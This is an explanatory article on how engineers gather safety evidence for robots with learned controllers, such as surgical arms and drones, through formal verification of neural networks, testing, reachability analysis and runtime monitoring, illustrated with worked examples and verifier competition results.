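# Formal verification, testing and post-deployment monitoring of safety-critical robots

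## Safety-critical robots, learned controllers and three kinds of evidence

A safety-critical robot is one whose failure can injure or kill someone, such as a surgical arm, a self-driving car or a factory machine that works beside people. Engineers have three ways of gathering evidence that a robot is safe enough to use. They can prove mathematically that a model of the robot obeys a stated rule (formal verification), try the robot out before release (testing), and watch it in use (post-deployment monitoring). These methods are older than today's robots, many of which take some or all of their commands from neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that a computer fits to recorded examples, and nobody can check one by reading it.

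### Sensing, deciding and acting

A robot repeats a short cycle in which sensors take measurements, a controller turns them into commands, and motors carry out the commands. The sensors then measure the slightly changed surroundings. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical system in which two robot arms remove a live rabbit's appendix. Five times a second, the controller takes an image from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) and the position of each instrument, and computes the next short series of movements for both arms.

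Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. In robotic surgery, the plant is the robot's arm, the instrument and the tissue it touches. Engineers use equations to describe how the plant's state (positions, speeds, forces) responds to a command. The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which each command changes the state that the controller reads next.

A learned controller can score well on recordings yet perform badly when it drives the robot. Yee and colleagues tested 31 designs in both ways. On recordings, they measured how far the network's commands departed from the surgeon's. They also let the network drive simulated arms, with 16 attempts per design, and counted an attempt as unsafe if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point into the body. When they let training adjust more of the image-processing network, the error on recordings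 fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but unsafe attempts rose from one to 11 of 16. In another comparison, they kept the same network and changed only how many movements the robot carried out before the controller computed a new plan. Reducing that number from three to one raised unsafe attempts from three to 11.

Sixteen attempts is a small sample, but differences that large are hard to attribute to chance. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the recordings show only situations the surgeon created. When the network controls the instrument, its small errors add up and can move the instrument to positions that appear in no recording.

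### Hand-written and learned controllers

An engineer who writes a controller by hand specifies what the robot should do in each situation. For example, one line might halve the arm's speed within 5 mm of tissue. Another engineer can read that line, work out when it applies and look for cases the first engineer missed. But hand-written controllers are narrow. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) notes that traditional autonomous surgical systems typically handle a single task in a single setting, such as suturing or steering the endoscope, and do not carry over to others.

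A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network trained to turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In surgery, the network often learns by imitation learning, in which people record demonstrations of the task and a computer adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is close to what the demonstrator did. Yee and colleagues used 849 demonstrations, a little over two hours of recording. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 160 to train an arm to assist a surgeon by grabbing, pulling and releasing the thread at every stitch. The best of their four kinds of policy completed 92% of stitches in a live trial with a surgeon. Earlier systems described in *SurgVIL* (2026), SRT and SRT-H, applied imitation learning to the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot.

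An engineer can learn very little from reading the code of a learned controller. The code multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats. A network that cuts tissue and one that folds laundry can use the same steps with different weights. The image-processing part of the rabbit controller alone has 85.7 million weights, and an engineer cannot point to one that means "slow down near tissue".

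Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey attempts to apply mathematical proof to learned controllers. They note that learned policies are hard to interpret, cope poorly with situations unlike their training data, and can be misled by inputs that an adversary has crafted. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. Yee and colleagues ran into it with a separate network meant to recognise which phase of the operation the robot had reached. With the endoscope used on live animals, the network matched the surgeon's answer on only 24.6% of control steps, so the surgeon set the phase by pressing a key.

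### How much surgical robots do by themselves

*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes an autonomous device as one that performs certain tasks or makes decisions with little or no human intervention. It treats autonomy as a spectrum, and most surgical robots on sale are near the end with the most human control. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) found 49 robots in the FDA's records from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 42 work under the surgeon's continuous control, four can carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task, and three, the most autonomous, can draw up a plan for the individual patient.

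The da Vinci is the standard surgeon-driven machine, and the surgeon controls every movement of its instruments. Surgeons carried out about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to company figures that Yee and colleagues cite. At the other end of Lee and colleagues' list, at level 3 of 5, is the TSolution One, an orthopaedic robot that plans the cut for a patient's anatomy and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. A level number means little without its scale; *Surgery 4.0* uses a different one and puts robotic bone milling at level 4.

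A robot can also be autonomous without learning, by following a fixed program that an engineer can read. Lee and colleagues found no mention of machine learning in either the FDA documents or the marketing for the TSolution One, which is among the most autonomous robots in their review.

Maestro, a two-armed system from the French company Moon Surgical, is a robot already on the market that uses machine learning. Its arms hold a laparoscope (an endoscope for abdominal surgery) and other instruments. The surgeon moves an instrument freely by its handle while the motors cancel its weight, and the arm keeps it in place when the surgeon lets go. In March 2025, the FDA cleared an added function, ScoPilot, for sale (FDA, 2025). When the surgeon switches it on, software finds the surgical tools in the video and the arm moves the laparoscope to follow the tool the surgeon has chosen.

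Moon Surgical used machine learning to develop the software that finds the tip of the tool, then froze it so that it does not keep learning in the operating room. The clearance summary lists the generation of camera movements and the safety limits as separate functions, and does not mention learning in either. On that description, the learned part of Maestro handles perception and feeds a more conventional controller. If ScoPilot is wrong, the camera may still move to the wrong place. Agler compares Maestro with a Covidien product that also tracks instruments with machine learning but only marks on the screen where an instrument left the view, so an error there would show the surgeon a misplaced mark. Maestro has several layers of protection against faults, including duplicate position sensors on its motorised axes, limits on speed and force, and brakes that engage when power fails.

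The product has kept changing. In June, the FDA (2025) granted a second clearance that included advance permission for certain kinds of retraining. A later software version adds automated positioning of the machine before surgery and an updated ScoPilot, according to the company announcement *Moon Surgical Announces Maestro® Software Version 2.7* (Surgical Robotics Technology).

The rabbit experiments went much further than this. The surgeon placed the instruments, set the phase and could take back control at any time, but between those interventions a learned controller moved both arms and switched on the electric current that cut the tissue. It finished the operation in three of four animals, in runs of roughly 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a protective limit on the arm's joints stopped the machine before the controller had commanded any movement, and the team completed the procedure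 by hand.

### From a hazard to a specification

Safety engineers distinguish harm, hazard and risk. Harm is an injury, such as a perforated bowel. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a sharp instrument moving near the bowel. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The same hazard can therefore carry very different risks. For example, slowing the instrument may reduce the risk even though the hazard remains.

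Agler's list of hazards that autonomy introduces includes a machine error that takes effect before anyone can interrupt it, a system that fails to adapt to unusual anatomy, a clinician who defers to the machine when it is wrong, and an operator who has lost track of what the device or the patient is doing. Engineers can turn some of these into precise requirements. Others, like the inattentive operator, are hard to express as a condition on the robot's state and need different remedies, such as trials with real users.

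A specification is a precise statement of what a system must always or never do. To turn a hazard into a specification, an engineer picks a quantity that the robot can measure or the model can compute, sets a limit on it, and states the period over which the limit applies.

Suppose a learned policy moves an instrument along one axis towards tissue. The tip is d millimetres from the tissue and approaches at a speed v of at most 20 mm/s, and the arm can brake at up to 200 mm/s². At each step the policy reads d and v and sends a command to the motor. The speed limit is modest compared with the 50 mm/s limit on the arms in the rabbit experiments, and the surgeons whose movements those arms copied sometimes exceeded 100 mm/s. The hazard is the moving tip, the harm is damage to the tissue, and the rule in words is that the instrument must never touch the tissue.

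Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules of this sort, about quantities that vary over time. Its basic statements, as Manganaris and colleagues set them out, take some function of the system's state and require it to be at least a given threshold. Further symbols combine these statements with "not", "and" and "or", and say when they must hold: always (□), eventually (◇), or until something else happens, each over a stated stretch of time. The rule for the instrument becomes

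□[0,∞) (d ≥ 0)

which reads "at every moment from the start onwards, the distance is at least 0". A negative d would mean that the tip has pushed into the tissue. At exactly d = 0 the tip has just reached the surface, and the formula allows that limiting case. An engineer who wants to exclude even the lightest graze can replace the 0 with a small margin.

The logic gives a verdict of true or false and also a score, called the robustness, that measures by how much a run satisfied or broke the rule. For this formula, the robustness is the smallest value of d during the run. A run whose closest approach was 3 mm scores 3, and a run in which the tip went half a millimetre into the tissue scores −0.5. Engineers can use these scores to rank runs that all passed and to look for the ones that nearly failed.

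An instrument that never moves obeys the rule perfectly. Yee and colleagues met this problem in practice, because some of their designs had few unsafe attempts and never closed the instrument's jaw on tissue. They therefore chose between designs by how often the robot completed the whole approach without a safety violation. In the simple example a second formula can demand progress, for instance

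◇[0,10] (−d ≥ −2)

which requires the tip to come within 2 mm of the tissue at some point in the first ten seconds. A pair of rules like this describes a useful robot better than the safety rule alone, though in what follows the safety rule matters most.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

Formal verification checks whether a model of the robot can break its specification in any permitted situation. For the instrument, the model would consist of the network's arithmetic, equations for how d and v change, and a stated set of starting distances and speeds. A successful proof shows that d stays at 0 or above from every one of those starting points, including the ones nobody would think to try. If the model can break the specification, some methods return a counterexample, a particular run in which it does.

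The guarantee holds only to the extent that the model matches the robot. If the equations assume that braking begins as soon as the command is sent, the proof describes an arm that responds faster than real ones do. Yee and colleagues measured a delay of 85 milliseconds before their robot arms began to respond to a command, and the arms then responded gradually.

Testing shows what the system did in the cases that someone tried. An engineer can send the real instrument towards real tissue many times and record the smallest d in each run. The friction, delays and sensor noise are real, so no equation has to describe them. But a thousand good runs don't guarantee that the next will be good, particularly if the next patient differs from those before. Engineers can improve their chances of finding faults through falsification, in which a search procedure looks for an input that makes the system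 violate its specification. Manganaris and colleagues consider falsification effective for finding faults but weaker than verification as a guarantee, since a search that finds nothing may have missed a fault. Much testing also takes place in simulators, where tests are cheap to run but the physics is again a model.

Monitoring deals with the cases that occur in use. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a robot as it works and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. In the rabbit operations, software was set to abort if an instrument's shaft moved more than 5 mm from its entry point, and the deviation never exceeded 0.84 mm while the policy was in control. Makers and regulators also monitor all the machines in service by collecting reports of injuries and malfunctions. A runtime monitor does not need a list of situations drawn up in advance, and it uses data from the actual patient.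 However, it has to raise the alarm before d reaches 0, because an alarm at 0 would be too late to stop a moving instrument.

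## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

The simplest proofs about a learned controller leave out the robot and treat the trained network as a fixed function f. They show that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For the instrument approaching tissue, X could be every combination of a distance from 1 to 2 mm and a speed from 10 to 20 mm/s, and Y could be the commands that brake the arm. X contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time can't prove the property.

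A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a property. It can return "proved" or a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or stop without an answer. A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, so one that never gives an answer is sound but useless. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property.

SobolBox is an unsound verifier. It runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and returns "proved" if those satisfy the property. The search can miss the input that produces the true extreme, so SobolBox may return "proved" for a property that is false. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", as quoted in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

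### Bounding the output

Many networks are built from weighted sums and a function called ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The sums are easy to reason about because they are linear. The ReLUs are harder because each can be active (passing its input on) or inactive (returning 0).

A tiny network is enough to show the main methods. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

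y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The property to prove is that y is at least 0.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, carry a lower and an upper limit through each step of the calculation. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], and so does its ReLU. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second ReLU from the first puts y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The interval [−1, 2] contains every possible output, but it is too wide to prove the property, because the method treats the two terms as independent when both depend on x1. An output of −1 would require x1 + x2 = 0, which means x1 = 0, and also x1 − x2 = 1, which means x1 = 1.

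One remedy is to cut the input set into small pieces and bound each piece separately. With 10,000 squares of side 0.01, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.01 on y. The bound never quite reaches 0, however small the squares are. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the same grid over five inputs would need ten billion boxes.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

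αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α is any slope from 0 to 1. In the example, x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first ReLU is always active and needs no approximation. For the second, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Substituting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1/2 + 3x2/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so y is at least −1/2. This is better than −1 but still not enough. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes α that give the tightest bounds. It can't help here, because the lower bound on y uses only the upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

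### Splitting into cases

Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 removes the remaining error, which comes from one undecided ReLU. If x1 − x2 is at least 0, then y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, which lies in [0, 2]. If x1 − x2 is at most 0, the second ReLU returns 0 and y = x1 + x2, which also lies in [0, 2]. The two cases cover every input, so y is never negative. Without the simplification to 2x2 in the first case, interval bounds would again give a lower bound of −1.

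Exact solvers search for a counterexample to the property. In this example, that would be a pair of inputs in range with y below 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. The algorithm stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, which may be inconsistent at first, and repairs the mismatches as it goes. In the paper's experiments, it split a ReLU into active and inactive cases only after five attempts at repair. If it finds values that satisfy every constraint, they form a counterexample, and if every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds. In the tiny network, 2x2 < 0 and x1 + x2 < 0 are both impossible, so no counterexample exists.

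Branch and bound combines case-splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits an undecided ReLU or the input set and computes new bounds for each part. It drops every part whose bound proves the property and keeps splitting the others. The α,β-CROWN program runs branch and bound on graphics processors, using linear relaxation to compute the bounds. The β in its name refers to a technique that tightens the bounds by using the assumption made at each split, such as "this ReLU is inactive".

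### Why the worst case is slow

Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs in a network with n ReLUs means solving up to 2ⁿ linear problems, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. Good verifiers avoid most of these cases, but there is a theoretical reason to expect that some networks will always be too hard for them to verify.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means the problem is in the class NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once.

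The proof starts from a well-known NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Katz and colleagues showed how to build a network that answers it. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3:

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. Another part of the construction keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, and no known algorithm can do that.

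The theorem concerns the worst case, and practical networks are often much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that after they split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the rest. Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas can be solvable in practice when they are small. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four programs solved them all. But run time remains hard to predict, and a larger input set can make the same network far slower to verify.

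### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn and how sharply. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters (weights and other trained numbers). Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side.

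Earlier certification work had relied on tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and verifiers at the time could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. One requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A low score means the advice is good. They proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks in nearly 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. Checking that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead took under eight hours for 42 networks.

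Some properties were false. One network was supposed to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in a certain situation, but after 11 hours Reluplex found an input for which it gave neither. Simulations had already shown the same kind of disagreement between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In another case, 35 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring option for a distant, slow aircraft. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore result from a badly chosen specification as well as from a faulty network.

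The same ten properties, applied to the networks they concern, now form a standard set of 186 problems. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The set includes a property on which Reluplex had run out of time. α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds on many of the problems. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware and part from better methods. Within the same limit, a program that used interval bounds and split the inputs proved 85 of the 139 true properties, and one that used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting proved 54.

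These results concern the advice a network gives at a single moment. Whether aircraft that follow this advice stay apart also depends on how they fly.

### What verifiers can do now

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on shared problems with hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of them (94%). These results were 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so "solved" doesn't mean that the network was safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, when it solved 2,575 problems from a different set.

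The table gives results for α,β-CROWN on some of the 2026 problems, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Time limit for each | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 62% |
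| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, the largest network in the contest, but failed on more than a third of the problems about transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. This is partly due to the choice of problems. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, and the transformer set excludes problems that a simple CROWN-like method could already prove. Another reason is that transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

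The overall 94% also overstates what the tools can do, because nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers and the participating teams voted on which problem sets to include. The winner solved 63% of a set of 60 problems chosen to span a wide range of difficulty, even though the networks in that set had been trained specifically to make proofs easier.

Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers marked incorrect, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

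The totals may include undetected false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they generally detect a false proof only when another program finds a valid counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, against 123 for α,β-CROWN, and no competitor contradicted it. But the designers of these problems had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers. The 77 additional proofs may be correct, but the contest gives little evidence either way. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every program to output a proof that others can check.

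### Local robustness

Many of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a radius δ, if it gives the same label to every input whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most δ. For an image, the numbers are the pixels' brightness values. For ACAS Xu, local robustness means small changes in the measured distance, angles and speeds do not change the advice.

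Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five inputs and several radii. At one input, they found a counterexample for a radius of 0.05 but proved robustness for 0.025. At another, proving robustness took six seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

Such a proof rules out every harmful change within the radius, including those that an attacker might design. It doesn't show that the label is right. If the network mistakes a blood vessel for a duct in the original image, the proof shows only that it makes the same mistake on all nearby images. The proof also doesn't cover the next image from the camera unless that image lies within the radius. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which compares every pair of nearby inputs. Proving it requires two copies of the network in the same problem, and they could do this only for small networks.

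The radii are often tiny. One problem set in the competition tests whether a network still recognises an object after a robot's indoor camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A working robot's camera moves much further, and smoke or blood on a lens changes an image in ways that a limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't describe.

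Networks can be proved robust at larger radii, but they are less accurate. The competition report gives results for networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its full range, one network labelled 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66%. When the limit was 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

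### Rounding

The mathematics above treats numbers as exact, but computers usually store them to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so even the order of additions can change the result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum in parentheses rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

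Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. The verifier's calculations may be slightly off, so that it reports a lower bound just above 0 when the correct bound is just below. The network on the robot may also produce slightly different outputs from the idealised network in the proof, particularly if it runs on another kind of chip. Small errors of either kind can invalidate the result only when the property holds by a narrow margin.

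Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex method is sound in exact arithmetic, but their program used rounded arithmetic because exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness. A stricter solution is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say their tool remains sound under rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't say the same for graphics processors.

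The problem became visible in the 2025 competition, when some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice. When they accepted only counterexamples that worked exactly on the organisers' machine, three programs had incorrect answers, with counts of 55, 5 and 2. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, more counterexamples contradicted other programs' proofs, so five programs had incorrect answers and the highest count rose to 437. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect answers under either rule.

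Many of the extra errors may not be real. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem, so one program can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed version. In 2026, the organisers stopped using near misses to overturn proofs. They also note that their reference calculation is rounded, so the verdict on a very close case can still depend on the software and hardware.

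### How large robot controllers are

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, around 50 times as many as VGGNet-16 and more than 500,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

Some learned controllers are smaller. The image-processing part of the rabbit controller, for example, is smaller than VGGNet-16. But the proofs for VGGNet-16 show only that small changes to particular images don't change the label. A useful proof about the surgical controller would have to cover the range of images an endoscope might produce and relate them to safe movements of two arms.

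Researchers have also tried to obtain guarantees for language models, which resemble the part of a vision-language-action model that processes text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method tested on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The method estimates how much the output can change when the numbers representing the text change slightly, then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified that the predicted next word would stay the same in 54% of cases for one tested size of change, but some certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 removed the errors found in testing and lowered the share certified to 40%. Because the factor was chosen by experiment, these certificates are weaker evidence than a proof.

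Complete proofs about control are easiest for much smaller networks. One set of problems in the 2026 competition combines the controller of a drone flying in two dimensions with a network that approximates the drone's motion. Together they have 275 parameters and six inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 properties in the set.

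## Proving that the robot and its controller together avoid unsafe states

A network can satisfy every property that a verifier has proved about it and still drive a robot into an unsafe state. Suppose a verifier has proved that the instrument's network brakes whenever the tip is 1 to 2 mm from the tissue and moving at 10 to 20 mm/s. If the network brakes at only 80 mm/s², a tip moving at 20 mm/s needs 2.5 mm to stop, so from 2 mm away it hits the tissue. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only a single command, and the collision depends on how the arm responds to a series of commands.

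Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, also distinguish specifications for a network, which usually restrict its outputs, from specifications for a control system, which restrict the states of the plant. To prove that a control system meets its specification, a verifier has to include the equations of motion.

### Reachability analysis

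The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. If the reachable set contains no unsafe states, no run of the model from those starting states can be unsafe. The exact set usually has too complicated a shape to compute, so verifiers compute a larger, simpler set that encloses it. Safety is proved if this larger set contains no unsafe states, but the result is inconclusive if it does, because the robot may never be able to enter them.

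The verifier repeats the same calculation for each control step:

1. Enclose the current states in a simple set, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
3. Push the states and commands through the equations of motion, which gives a set that encloses the next states.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states.

For the instrument, suppose d lies between 2.9 and 3.1 mm and v between 19 and 20 mm/s. A verifier has shown that for all these states the network commands an acceleration a between −120 and −80 mm/s², where a negative number means braking. The arm holds each command for h = 0.05 seconds. Over one step, the equations of motion are

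new v = v + ah

new d = d − vh − ah²/2

The fastest start and the weakest braking give the highest possible speed, 20 − 80 × 0.05 = 16 mm/s. The lowest is 19 − 120 × 0.05 = 13 mm/s. The smallest possible distance is 2.9 − 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.00 mm, and the largest is 3.1 − 0.95 + 0.15 = 2.30 mm. After one step, v lies in [13, 16] and d in [2.00, 2.30]. This box does not overlap the unsafe states, where d is below 0, and it becomes the starting set for the next step.

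Here the tip approaches the tissue throughout the step, so d is smallest at the end. In general, a verifier also has to enclose the states between control steps, because a robot could enter an unsafe region and leave it before the next command. The proof covers only the period the verifier has computed. Proofs for unlimited time need the certificates described in the next section.

### Why enclosures grow

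In that step, the range of speeds widened from 1 to 3 mm/s, and the range of distances from 0.2 to 0.3 mm. If the bounds on the command stayed the same, the widths after three steps would be 7 mm/s and 0.8 mm. Usually the bounds on the command widen too, because a larger box contains more varied situations. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, identifies this feedback as a basic difficulty, since any looseness in the bounds on the network's output carries over to its next input. Suppose that after two steps the bounds widened to include no braking at all. The lower limit on d would then fall by 0.6 mm per step and pass 0 three steps later, so the proof would fail even if the real instrument always stopped in time.

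Much of this growth is an artefact of the calculation, which combined the fastest start with the weakest braking. A sensible network brakes harder when the tip moves faster. Suppose it commands −80 mm/s² at 19 mm/s and −120 mm/s² at 20 mm/s, and varies linearly in between. A tip that starts at 19 mm/s then slows to 15, and one that starts at 20 slows to 14. The true range of speeds is [14, 15], which is no wider than before, and the true range of distances is [2.05, 2.25]. The box is larger because it does not record how the command depends on the speed.

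Manganaris and colleagues report that early tools often had large errors of this sort. Some bounded the network with one program and passed the result to another that handled the equations of motion. Newer tools try to keep the relation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats the network and the equations as a single function and bounds them together.

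A zonotope is a set that can store such relations. It describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1, and several quantities can share an unknown. In the example, the speed is 19.5 + 0.5p and the command is −100 − 20p, with the same unknown p in both. Substituting them into the equation for the new speed gives 14.5 − 0.5p, whose range is exactly [14, 15]. Real networks aren't linear, so the verifier has to add more unknowns to cover the error of approximating them linearly, and these still accumulate. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the unknowns, so they can describe curved sets.

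A Taylor model represents each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. This suits equations of motion that contain sines, cosines or products, because the polynomial approximates the nonlinear dependence on the starting state and only the small interval loses information.

Boxes are especially imprecise when the motion rotates the set, as when a vehicle turns. A tilted rectangle fits only inside a larger upright box, and if that box tilts in the next step, it needs a still larger one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give this as the likely reason their program, CLIPPER, took 79 seconds to verify a simple vehicle model when a program based on zonotopes took 13. CLIPPER reports its reachable sets as boxes and makes up for the lost precision by splitting more.

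Splitting the starting set into pieces tightens the bounds but multiplies the work, as it does for a network on its own. Li and colleagues note that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, but halving the range of each of 12 variables already gives 4,096 pieces.

### The ARCH-COMP 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, has a category for physical systems with neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the physical system. JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes (shapes with flat faces).

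The networks are small. None has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The controllers take at most 12 inputs, which are state values such as positions and speeds rather than camera images.

The table shows some of the results and computing times that Sasaki and colleagues reported. A dash means they reported no result.

| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
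|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s | violated, 0.03 s |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | 4 | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
| Airplane | 12 | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided | – |
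| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | undecided | – |
| Navigation, trained for verifiability | 4 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to climb to about 1 m and settle there within five seconds. Its starting position and velocity can each vary by up to 0.4 in either direction along every axis, but its starting angles and rotation rates are exactly zero. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone meets this requirement from every allowed starting state. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower.

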